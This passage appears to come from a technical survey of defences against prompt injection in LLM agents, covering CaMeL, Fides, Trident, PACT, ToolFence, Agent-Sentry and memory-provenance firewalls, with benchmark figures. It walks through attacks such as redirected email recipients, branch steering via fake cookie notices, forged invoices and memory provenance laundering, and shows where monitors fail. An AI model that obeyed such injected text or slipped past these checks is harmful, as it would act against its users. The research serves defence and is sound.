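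The main burden is that somebody has to write and maintain the rules. If they are too strict, the user faces a stream of approval requests. Willison is especially wary of any design that expects ordinary users to think about security rules, because he finds them hard himself after two decades working on application security.

Like the Dual LLM pattern, CaMeL lets the false bankruptcy claim through, because a workable rule must allow the body of the email to include text from the page.

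### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

A plan made in advance suits some tasks better than others. Costa and colleagues give a precise test. Let *D* be the set of possible states of the data that the agent's tools can reach. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in an answer, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

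⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

Otherwise it is data-dependent.

Summarising the user's three latest emails and sending the summary to a colleague is a data-independent task. The same tool calls work whatever the emails contain, as long as the planning model can refer to the emails and the summary by name. Checking those emails for a meeting request, and creating a calendar event if there is one, is data-dependent because the emails' contents determine whether the agent has to call the calendar tool or stop.

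A planning model that handles only variable names can complete the first task but not the second, because it gets no information about whether anyone asked for a meeting. A program can solve this with an if-statement that tests an answer from the quarantined model, provided the planning model can list the possible cases in advance. It can't do so when the untrusted text itself specifies what to do, as with the request "deal with whatever this email asks for".

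Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by this test. They found that 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with about 43% each of the banking and Slack tasks. A design that fails on data-dependent tasks can therefore look much better in one setting than in another.

Foerster and colleagues extended advance planning to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action. In this design, the planning model never sees the screen, so it writes a branch for every situation it can anticipate, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice that covers the page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, and around half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. On OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop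 applications, the agent achieved at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen.

### Fides and the restricted answer

Fides has a basic version, the labelled loop, and a fuller version that also uses variables. The planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program first, so it can respond to what it has seen. Costa and colleagues added two features that control what the model sees.

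The first decides what to hide. The Dual LLM controller hides every tool result, but Fides hides only the pieces that would raise the conversation's label if shown. It compares each piece's label with the conversation's current label, moves any piece with a more restrictive label into a variable, and leaves the rest visible. If the agent lists the user's inbox, the planning model might see the authenticated sender addresses but only variable names in place of the messages. The conversation stays trusted, so reading the inbox doesn't taint a later request to move a meeting.

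A partial view can also mislead the planning model. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change their bank password if there is a suspicious transaction. Fides showed the planning model the trusted dates and amounts but hid the untrusted descriptions. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without querying the description. It broke no rule and AgentDojo counted the task as a success, but the model had acted without some of the evidence.

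The second addition restricts what the quarantined model can return to the planning model. When the planning model queries a hidden text, it specifies the type of answer as well as the question. The type can be a yes-or-no value or a choice from a list, and the software forces the answer to fit it. Fides would handle the meeting request as follows.

1. Read the three emails and store them in a variable.
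2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and accept only yes or no.
3. Show the answer to the planning model.
4. If the answer is yes, ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, and store these in another variable without showing them to the planning model.
5. Create the calendar event from that variable.

An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Fides adds the type to the label and ranks types by how much information they can hold, from yes-or-no values to lists of options to free text. A rule can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer as grounds for an action while rejecting an untrusted paragraph. Accepting the answer is a form of endorsement, which means deliberately treating some untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose.

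Costa and colleagues left the forced types out of the version they tested on AgentDojo because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them. Their AgentDojo results therefore do not measure how well typed answers work.

### Typed answers in working agents

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents whose planning models receive only typed answers: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values, choices from a fixed list, and short collections of these. The designer decides in advance which fields the quarantined model must fill in.

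- The shopping agent has to consider customer reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planning model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.
- The calendar agent negotiates a meeting by email. Its planning model sees a list of time slots that the other person has suggested.
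- The bug-fixing agent works from a public bug report. The quarantined model supplies a type of bug from a fixed list, along with the numbers of suspicious files and lines. A planner that has not read the report writes three possible repair plans, and a quarantined judge that has read it returns the number of the best one.

| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without the defence | Successful attacks with it |
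|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce performance where the useful information fits into a few numbers or time slots. The bug-fixing agent, however, succeeded about a third less often, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to how much a repair depends on the reporter's own description. They also needed considerable testing to find a good set of fields for that agent.

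The zeros in the last column refer to injected instructions. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the attacks they defend against, and acknowledge that an attacker could cause the quarantined model to fill in the fields misleadingly. The median protects the shopping agent from one dishonest review, but a seller who writes most of the reviews can set the score.

Web browsing is a harder setting, because a page mixes the site's own buttons and menus with text from strangers, and the agent needs the buttons to do anything. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using the Document Object Model, the tree of elements a browser draws a page from. The site's owner marks the elements that can hold outside content, and software replaces each one with a placeholder, such as "review" and a number, before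 the agent sees the page. The agent can then ask a quarantined model typed questions about a placeholder. It may ask at most five about each element and offer at most ten options. These limits keep the agent from spelling out hidden text letter by letter.

On ten test websites, three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Around 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent saw less clutter. On GitLab, a code-sharing site, the typed answers were too narrow for some tasks, such as naming a project's main contributor. For these, the quarantined model could return free text if the user approved it first.

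Nikolić and colleagues also planted twelve kinds of attack in GitLab pages. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against the masked one. When the researchers deliberately left the attacked element unmasked, the rate rose to 6%. The guarantee therefore depends on correct marking, and most sites do not mark anything yet. A model that saw only the pages' structure, with all text removed, found most of the untrusted elements on three popular sites but missed some on two of them.

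### What one bit can decide

All these designs rely on the argument that a short, restricted answer cannot carry an instruction. The argument is sound for a yes or a no, but doubtful for short pieces of text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to let a coding agent see function names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documentation, and suspects that a creative attacker could fit something harmful into a name.

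Limiting the quarantined model's output to a few bits limits how many alternatives an attacker can choose between, but an attacker may need only two. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel an order if the supplier has gone bankrupt, and an attacker plants a false report of bankruptcy on a page the agent reads. The planning model has the quarantined model check whether the page reports a bankruptcy, the quarantined model returns "yes", and the agent cancels the order. One bit is enough for the attack, and the quarantined model doesn't have to make a mistake, because the page does report a bankruptcy.

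Nikolić and colleagues looked for cases like this in their own system by assuming that an attacker could choose any answer of the right type. Most of what they found only stopped the agent from finishing its work, but two cases affected security. In one, the user wants to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the masked project names, so it asks the quarantined model whether each one is "dotfiles", one at a time, and acts on the first yes. If the model wrongly says yes to the attacker's project, the agent invites Marko to that project. In the other, the user wants to give "stefan01" access to a project, and the attacker has registered a similar username that causes the quarantined model to say yes. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

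Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering, because the attacker makes the agent take a branch that the planning model wrote for a different situation. In their work, plans routinely include a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The planning model wrote that step in advance for real notices, so the agent clicks on the fake one and arrives at the attacker's site.

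One response is to limit what each branch may do. COBRA, the system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), sets these limits before the run and checks every web request and tool call against them. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four published test suites. This works well when the wrong branch leads to actions the user would never want. It can't prevent the order from being cancelled, because a branch for a bankrupt supplier has to permit the cancellation.

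### Trident and the information budget

Small answers also add up. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers, and an agent that replans after each answer can end up with a different plan for each combination. *Trident* (2026) presents an agent that counts the bits in the answers and stops when the total reaches a limit.

Trident uses three models: a planning model, a quarantined model and a policy model. The policy model writes the security rules for the task before the agent reads any untrusted data. It receives only the user's request, the tool descriptions and a standing policy from an administrator. It is not given the planning model's proposals, because untrusted answers may have influenced them. An ordinary program called the reference monitor checks the output of all three models.

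In the main example, Jane has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event, and the user tells the agent to do what the email asks and pay from the team account. The plan depends on what the email says, so the planning model sends the quarantined model a form to fill in. Whether the email contains an invoice counts as one bit, and which of three approved vendors sent it counts as log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. The invoice amount and a draft reply count as zero bits, because they come back as variables that the planning model can use but not read.

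An attacker has added a line to the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. The payment rule accepts an account number only if it comes from the company's vendor records, so the monitor blocks payment to the new account. No trusted record contains the amount, so the rule has to accept the figure in the email, up to a cap of $5,000.

The administrator sets two budgets in bits. The influence budget β covers the answers that the planning model sees. The feedback budget σ covers signals such as a refused call, which can also reveal something about the hidden text. *Trident* proves, with a computer-checked proof, that if everything else stays fixed, an attacker's text can lead to at most

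2<sup>β + σ</sup>

different observable runs, where a run consists of the planning model's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that the agent makes. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the run at all.

The bound is loose at the budgets that real tasks need. In Trident's tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. 24 bits allow almost 17 million different runs. Trident's designers set the budgets too high to have any effect in the main tests, and they attribute the results to the hidden text, the rules and the user's review.

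Trident was tested on ReplanInject, a new suite of 45 tasks. In nearly all of them, the agent has to take part of its plan from the same text that carries the attack. The tests used four older or smaller models because the newest ones resist most injections without help. Under attack, Trident completed between 54% and 74% of the tasks, depending on the model. CaMeL and Fides completed fewer than 10% when they could not ask the user for approval, but when Fides could ask, it completed more tasks than Trident with one model. No attack succeeded against Trident if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, while between 3.4% and 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything.

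Most of those successes came from tasks like the caterer's email, where the text determines which actions to take and the attacker's request looks like one more item on the list. Trident also completed only 22% to 41% of these tasks under attack. The monitor can show the user that a value came from an untrusted email, but the user has to decide whether the request is genuine.

*Twin Agent* (2026) takes a looser approach to the same problem: one agent explores the untrusted material and passes compact hints to a second agent that carries out the task. Raising the limit on hints makes the pair more useful but less secure. The design greatly reduced successful attacks in tests, but it offers no guarantee like Trident's.

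Trident does not verify whether a claim is true. A false answer that fits the form reaches the planning model, and a misleading summary that leads to no tool call goes unchecked. If the caterer served 50 meals but invoices for 80, and the total is under the cap, Trident will pay the inflated amount to the correct account.

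## Checking origin before a tool runs

In most of these designs, the last chance to stop a corrupted action comes just before the software runs a tool. At that point, the software can check the call, and any record of where its values came from, against a rule.

### The two rules in Fides

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for Fides. The first is about integrity and applies to consequential calls, such as sending money or deleting a file. The call may go ahead only if the choice of tool *f* and all of its arguments *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>n</sub>* are trusted:

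ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a<sub>n</sub>*) = (T, any confidentiality label)

The second rule is about confidentiality and applies to calls that send information somewhere. Let *R* be the people who will receive argument *a*, and let *S*(*a*) be the people allowed to read it. The call may go ahead only if

*R* ⊆ *S*(*a*)

The rules stop different things, as four example calls show.

| Call | Integrity rule alone | Confidentiality rule alone | Both rules |
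|---|---|---|---|
| A web page persuades the agent to delete a file | blocks | allows | block |
| A web page persuades the agent to email a secret file to a stranger | blocks | blocks | block |
| The agent has read nothing untrusted and emails a secret file to a stranger | allows | blocks | block |
| The agent emails the boss a summary of a public web page, as the user asked | blocks | allows | block |

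The confidentiality rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it, because a hijacked agent still can't send information to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Under the integrity rule alone, an agent can leak secrets only when no untrusted text could have prompted it to. Costa and colleagues suggest treating such a leak as intentional. That is reasonable with respect to attackers, but a model can also misread a request and leak something by mistake.

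In the last row, the body of the email comes from an untrusted page, so the integrity rule blocks what the user asked for. Costa and colleagues therefore describe a looser version of the rule for sending messages, which requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but lets the message contain untrusted text. Fides can apply this version because its variables keep their own labels when passed into the call.

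The rules tested on AgentDojo were looser still. For calls such as payments and deletions, the software checked only the label on the choice of tool, not the labels on the arguments. It allowed an email if either the recipients were permitted readers or the choice of tool was trusted. Only one tool, which adds people to a calendar event, had to pass both checks.

Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks with these rules on, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent without them. But the tested rules would not have protected the user who asked an assistant to send Bob a document. The choice of tool is trusted in that case, so the assistant would still send the email to the attacker's address in the meeting notes.

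### A role for each argument

To catch the false address, the software needs a record of where each argument came from. An ordinary log isn't enough. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, points out that a log may show that an agent fetched a page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient, subject or body came from the page.

Fan and colleagues built a monitor called PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) around this distinction. Each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles, and each role requires a minimum level of trust. The four levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted constants set by the developer, the user's own words, the output of internal tools, and external material such as web pages and emails.

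| Role | Typical arguments | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | recipient, web address, file path, account | user |
| Command | shell command, query that changes a database | user or trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | password, access key | trusted constant |
| Content | message body, summary, report | external |
| Selector | identifier, filter, search term | set for each tool |
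| Control | option to overwrite a file, mode of operation | a cautious default |

Every value carries a tag with three parts: the set of sources *O* that contributed to it, its trust level τ, and a set *B* of checks it still has to pass. When the agent combines two values, the software merges their tags:

merge(⟨*O*<sub>1</sub>, τ<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>1</sub>⟩, ⟨*O*<sub>2</sub>, τ<sub>2</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>⟩) = ⟨*O*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *O*<sub>2</sub>, min(τ<sub>1</sub>, τ<sub>2</sub>), *B*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *B*<sub>2</sub>⟩

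When two values are combined, the result keeps every source and every outstanding check, and takes the lower of the two trust levels. This rule is as cautious as the join in Fides, but it also keeps the names of the sources, as CaMeL's tags do. Before a tool runs, the monitor confirms that each argument has enough trust for its role, has no source that the contract forbids, and has passed all its checks.

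Suppose the user types "summarise this page and email the summary to boss@company.com". The email call then has two arguments:

- The recipient has the tag ⟨{user}, user, ∅⟩. Its role is target, which requires at least the user's level of trust, so it passes.
- The body has the tag ⟨{user, web page}, external, ∅⟩, because it combines the user's request with the page's text. Its role is content, which accepts external material, so it passes too.

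If the agent follows an instruction on the page to use another address, the recipient's tag becomes ⟨{web page}, external, ∅⟩. External is below user, so the monitor blocks the call without needing to detect that the instruction is malicious.

The case is harder when the user writes only "my boss", because the address then comes from the company address book. By default, an internal tool's output ranks below the user's words, so PACT would block the email. The developer can solve this by giving the address book's output more trust, or by naming a trusted procedure that can approve values that fail a check. This approval is a form of endorsement. It applies only to stated roles, raises trust only up to a set limit and leaves the original sources in the tag, so an address approved as a recipient can't later pass as a command.

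### The harmless email and the hijacked one

Fan and colleagues prove that flat monitors cannot handle the email task correctly. They define a flat monitor as one that labels each tool as sensitive or not, and blocks a call to a sensitive tool if any argument's trust level is below a fixed threshold. The proof compares two runs of the same email tool.

1. In the harmless run, the recipient comes from the user and the body comes from the web page.
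2. In the hijacked run, the recipient and the body both come from the web page.
3. Both calls contain an argument from the page, and a flat monitor considers nothing else, so it must treat them alike.
4. If it blocks them, it blocks the email the user wanted. If it allows them, the attacker chooses who receives the email.

A monitor with separate requirements for the recipient and the body allows the first and blocks the second. The theorem is correct but covers only monitors that ignore which argument is untrusted. PACT also makes a single decision about each call, but it uses more information than those monitors do.

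Fan and colleagues place Fides and CaMeL among the systems that check each call as a whole. That description fits the rules Costa and colleagues used in their AgentDojo tests, but rules in either system can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. PACT adds a standard set of roles that software can assign to new tools, and it works in an ordinary agent loop where the planning model reads everything.

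This affects how to read the main controlled test. Fan and colleagues wrote 17 scenarios involving email, files, code, calendars and similar tools, and supplied the correct provenance for every value. They compared PACT with their own simplified versions of Fides and CaMeL. Judging from the error counts, nine of the scenarios were harmless calls and eight were attacks.

| Monitor | Harmless calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
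|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Fides, reimplemented | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, reimplemented | 33.3% | 100% |
| PACT | 100% | 100% |

The row for Fides, which shows five of eight attacks missed, calls for caution. As Costa and colleagues state it, the integrity rule blocks any consequential call with an untrusted argument, so a faithful version would be unlikely to miss that many. The test supports the idea that different arguments need different requirements, but it does not show that PACT is better than the real systems.

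PACT also made no errors in tests on new scenarios, on attacks written after the contracts were fixed, and on tasks of up to 20 steps. All of these tests also gave it correct provenance.

Fan and colleagues then removed parts of PACT to measure what each contributed. Without roles, security stayed at 100% but utility fell from 100% to 40%, because the monitor applied one strict requirement to every argument and blocked harmless content. Without origin tracking across steps, utility stayed at 100% but security fell from 100% to 80%. The missed attacks passed a value through an intermediate tool. For example, if one tool fetches text from a web page and another reformats it, a monitor that considers only the latest step treats the text as the second tool's output. PACT's tag still lists the web page, so a contract that forbids web sources can block the text.

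Roles helped much less when Fan and colleagues ran a similar comparison in AgentDojo with inferred provenance. The agent completed 14.4% of tasks with a monitor that required every argument to have the user's level of trust, and 18.6% with PACT, a difference of four tasks out of 97.

### Inferring roles and origins

Outside a controlled test, PACT's software has to infer both the roles and the tags. It assigns roles from the names and descriptions of a tool's arguments, so "recipient" becomes a target and "summary" becomes content. When a name is ambiguous, the software assigns the stricter role unless the tool's description makes the role clear. For example, "query" might be search text in one tool and a database command in another.

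To find a value's origin, the software works through a series of tests:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, it gets that source's tag.
2. If it exactly matches part of an earlier tool result, it gets the tag of that result.
3. If it is clearly a reworked version of known values, it gets their merged tag.
4. If its origin is still unclear and it is a target, a command or another argument that directs the agent's powers, it gets a low-trust tag.
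5. For anything else, the software asks a language model, and uses a low-trust tag if the model is unsure.

This is inferred provenance, and it avoids much of the label creep in the basic labelled loop. The boss's address keeps the user's tag even if the model read an untrusted page before writing the address into the call. But the tag no longer records that the page could have influenced the decision to use that address.

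On 20 real tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, the software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4% of the time. These assignments are the weak point of the design. The monitor only compares tags with requirements, so a wrong tag can lead it to block useful work or let an attacker's value through. In AgentDojo, where PACT relied on inferred roles and tags, it completed fewer than half of the tasks even with the models for which it stopped every attack.

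Fan and colleagues also deliberately introduced wrong roles to measure their effect. With half of the roles wrong at random, and some general safety rules still active, PACT stopped 88% of attacks and completed 72% of harmless tasks. Systematic errors were much worse, and PACT stopped only 40% of attacks when every target had the role of content. The most serious remaining error is trusting a tool's output too much, because none of PACT's other safeguards makes up for it. For example, a developer who marks an inbox tool as internal would raise the trust level of every email from a stranger.

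PACT's results were more encouraging in a week-long trial, where it checked 280 calls to 15 tools, blocked all 13 attacks and let through all 267 harmless calls. Setting up the contracts beforehand took 75 minutes. Thirteen attacks are too few to show how often the inference would fail against an attacker who targets it.

### Recipients that come from data

PACT's default for targets works best when the user types the address or account, but people often don't. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, while another message tells the agent to pay a different account. Both account numbers come from tool results, and both payments would use the same tool and amount, so neither the tool's name nor a simple trust level distinguishes them.

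ToolFence links the recipient to the file the user named. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions, including which source may supply each sensitive argument. Ordinary software then checks each call against the list. If the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, another isolated model decides whether the request justifies adding it. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 0%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2 percentage points. However, an attacker who can edit the bill itself can still put a false account number in the approved place.

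*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) makes a finer distinction, between information and instructions from the same source. An email might list an address as someone's contact details, or it might contain a request to forward a report to that address. In the paper's system, SARA, a separate model reads each tool result and records any action the text urges, along with the proposed values. If the agent later uses one of those values in a call with real effects, the user's request must independently support it. The record remains even if the same address later appears in a harmless search result.

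In tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with two small older models, SARA reduced attack success rates from 15.8–33.3% to at most 0.63%. All of those attacks used planted instructions. A forged address-book entry doesn't urge any action, so it may leave no record, and SARA runs its full review only after some text in the task has urged an action. The design therefore suits planted instructions better than forged facts.

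### Learning from earlier runs

PACT and ToolFence check a call against written requirements. Agent-Sentry instead learns what provenance is normal for a particular agent. It requires the agent to report, with every tool call, which earlier result or part of the request supplied each value, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. Agent-Sentry removes these notes before it runs the tool and uses them to build a provenance graph. The points in the graph are the user's request and the tool calls, and the arrows show which call supplied which argument.

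The software then decides about each action in up to three stages.

1. A classifier compares the graph with earlier harmless and hijacked runs. It uses features such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted tools and the number of untrusted results a value passed through. It allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided. A second version of this stage replaces the trained classifier with combinations of eleven handwritten tests.
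2. For undecided calls, the software looks up recipients, accounts and similar values in a list from earlier harmless runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list or have a verifiable, trusted source, but an untrusted source can still send a familiar value to the next stage.
3. A language model reviews whatever remains. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument and short extracts from any untrusted text that supplied a value.

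*Agent-Sentry* illustrates the process with the address lily.white@gmail.com. In some AgentDojo tasks the user wants the agent to email Lily, and in others an attacker does. A fixed list of approved recipients must either let the attack through or block the emails the user wants. In the attack, the user asked only to delete a calendar event, and Lily's address came from a tool result. The first two stages leave the call undecided because of that origin, and the reviewing model then blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

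The results depend heavily on which runs the system learned from. Utility here means the share of recorded harmless runs that the system allowed.

| Runs used for learning | Runs used for testing | Utility, trained classifier | Attacks blocked, trained classifier | Utility, handwritten tests | Attacks blocked, handwritten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, larger set | Other runs from that set | 96.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
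| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from those suites | 69.1% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| New, larger set | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% | 90.9% | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | not tested | not tested | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline result is in the last row, where the system had already learned from the runs it was tested on. The rows above it better indicate how the system would handle new tasks. Attack blocking remains strong in those rows, but utility drops sharply on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Users in those suites often ask the agent to take a recipient or an amount from a file, which gives a harmless run the same provenance as an attack.

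It is also unclear how much of the success comes from provenance. On the larger set, the reviewing model working alone allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system. With a less carefully written prompt, those rates fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The first two stages make the system less dependent on that prompt and much faster, since only 3.1% of actions reach the reviewing model when the trained classifier comes first. The reviewing model also receives each argument's source, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a reviewer could do without provenance.

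The main weakness is that the agent reports its own sources, and an attacker may already have misled it. Agent-Sentry checks whether a copied value appears in the source the agent named, and searches untrusted results for values the agent attributed to the user. These checks catch simple false reports but are less useful when the agent has reworded or combined several sources. All the tests replayed recorded runs, so attackers could not adapt to the defence.

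### When every argument passes

Text that an agent reads can lead it to misuse a tool without supplying any of the tool's arguments. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the files in a folder, and text in one file leads the agent to try to delete the folder. The folder's path came from the user, so it is trusted enough to be a target and passes PACT's check. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantees. Fides's integrity rule covers them because it also checks the label on the choice of tool.

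An action-level monitor could also stop the deletion, since the user asked only for a summary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *PACE*, which follows untrusted values into each call and separately checks whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. When they tested the parts separately on 1,167 cases, the check on effects accounted for most of the improvement in security. This suggests that action-level monitors can catch much of what these test suites contain. But the suites mainly score harmful actions, so they largely miss the benefit of tracking when it exposes a false belief that leads to no forbidden action.

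Harmful material in a permitted field is a more basic problem. PACT, like CaMeL, lets the false claim about the supplier's bankruptcy through in the body of the email. On Agent-SafetyBench, which tests agent safety well beyond prompt injection, PACT blocked 90.1% of cases involving loss of property but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation. *Agent-Sentry* excludes misleading summaries from its scope and acknowledges that a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number could get past its reviewing model.

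Fides could require the body to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never email a summary of a public page. The integrity rule also blocks legitimate actions when a claim affects a decision. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an order if the supplier goes bankrupt. Once the agent has read the page, the rule blocks the cancellation, even if the supplier is bankrupt.

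## Keeping origin attached in long-term memory

Before a tool call, software can check a value's origin only if it still has a record of that origin. Keeping this record is harder for an agent with long-term memory, because the agent may make the call weeks after reading the page or email that supplied the value.

An agent's context lasts for one task or conversation. To carry information forward, the software saves notes about the user's preferences, useful facts and procedures that worked. Many agents use a language model to condense the history into short notes rather than saving it in full. This step is known as consolidation. In a later task, the software searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the new context.

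*MemSecBench* (2026) followed malicious content through 24 combinations of language model, memory system and agent software. On average, the agents stored it in 84.2% of cases, recalled it in 76.1%, let it shape a decision in 53.7% and completed the attack in 50.3%. *AgentCanary* (2026) planted risks in agents' memories before giving them ordinary tasks, and found that many agents appear to trust retrieved memories without checking them again.

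### How a web page's text becomes the user's habit

Consolidation can change where a piece of information seems to come from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page containing the text "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". An agent reads the page during one task, and the model that writes its memories stores "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup". When the user later asks for help with a monitor, the agent retrieves the note, which looks like the user's own procedure. In a test on a local web server, PM-A011 stood for posting a review, and the agent posted one.

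Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering. The note no longer contains the page's address or any wording that a filter might recognise as an attack. The page is also gone from the context, so a reviewer can't compare the note with it.

The tests used six small and medium-sized models to write the memories. In scenarios built on AgentDojo's tools, between 95.8% and 100% of the malicious cases produced a note that presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. Far fewer led to a harmful action in the next task. With one model, the attack succeeded in only 8.3% of cases, although 99.0% of the notes had the wrong apparent origin. Counting only harmful actions would make that agent look fairly safe, even though its memory was full of claims wrongly credited to the user.

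### A firewall for memory

Xu and colleagues propose a defence called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF). The model still writes the text of each memory, but the platform (the ordinary software around the model) writes the rest of the record, including the source, the trust level, the history of changes and whether the memory derives from outside material. If a web page contains the words "confirmed by the user", that phrase may appear in the memory's text, but it doesn't affect the trust level.

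The trust levels form a single scale:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

"Trusted tool" refers only to the tool itself, so if a trusted tool reads a stranger's email, the result counts as external. This rule is meant to avoid PACT's most serious remaining error, which was trusting a tool's output too much.

A memory can combine several sources, so PPMF assigns authority to each claim separately. Let *q* be a claim in a memory and supp(*q*) the observations that support it. Then

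auth(*q*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* ∈ supp(*q*) }

A claim therefore has no more authority than its least trusted supporting source. The only exception is a form of endorsement, in which the platform has recorded a confirmation for the same user, target, kind of action and scope.

When the agent proposes a tool call, PPMF works out which memories the call relies on:

1. If the call names particular memories, PPMF uses those.
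2. Otherwise, it converts the call's web addresses, accounts, files and similar targets to a standard form and looks for them in the records of the retrieved memories.
3. If several memories match, it keeps them all and applies the lowest trust level among them.
4. If the match is partial, ambiguous or missing, it counts every memory the agent retrieved.

These steps use no language model. They keep the system from trusting a target taken from a web page just because the user confirmed an unrelated memory. Finally, a gate compares the resulting trust level with the risk of the call.

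| Kind of call | Minimum trust | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | external | search, inspect a page |
| Navigation | user history | open a saved workflow |
| Outside effect | user-confirmed | send an email, post, delete a file |
| Purchase | user-confirmed | pay, book |
| Change of credentials | user-confirmed | update a password |

The PM-A011 note is external and posting a review is an outside effect, so the gate blocks the post unless the user confirms it. The agent can still use the note as background, so a false claim can appear in an answer shown to the user, as it can under Fides's default rules.

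### Attack success with and without PPMF

In each test, the agent stored a memory during one task, and that memory could lead to a harmful action in a later task.

| Test | Malicious cases | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, content filter | Successful attacks, PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built scenarios | 30 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Scenarios with more indirect wording | 30 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
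| Scenarios using AgentDojo's tools | 96 | 49.0% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Local web server | 20 | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Recorded AgentDojo runs | 629 | 100% | 51.8% | 0% |

PPMF also allowed every harmless action in these tests when the agent retrieved the right memory. On the recorded runs, Xu and colleagues added 20 distracting memories to each case. PPMF then allowed 99.0% of harmless actions if the agent retrieved 20 memories, but only 79.4% if it retrieved 10, because the user's confirmation was sometimes not among those 10. The content filter blocked every harmless action on the web server.

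The zeros are less impressive than they look because all the harmless cases, and none of the malicious ones, came with a recorded confirmation. A gate that requires a confirmation was almost certain to separate them. The tests are better evidence that the software applies its rule correctly than that harmless and malicious cases differ this consistently in real tasks.

Tests of separate parts of the design are more informative. Asking the memory-writing model to mention sources in its text, without a gate, did not help. With one small model, 96.7% of attacks in the hand-built scenarios succeeded, compared with 86.7% for ordinary notes. Filtering memories by apparent source after consolidation left the success rate at 86.7%, because consolidation had already removed the source information. The gate without reliable records stopped the attacks but also blocked every harmless action in those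 scenarios. The protection therefore needs both a record made when the data arrives and a check when the agent acts.

### When the labels are damaged

Xu and colleagues state that PPMF's guarantee holds only if the platform's labels are intact, and they damaged the labels on the recorded runs to find out what happens otherwise.

| Damage | Successful attacks | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
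| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of sources changed to "user history" | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered to "reading" | 11.2% | 100% |

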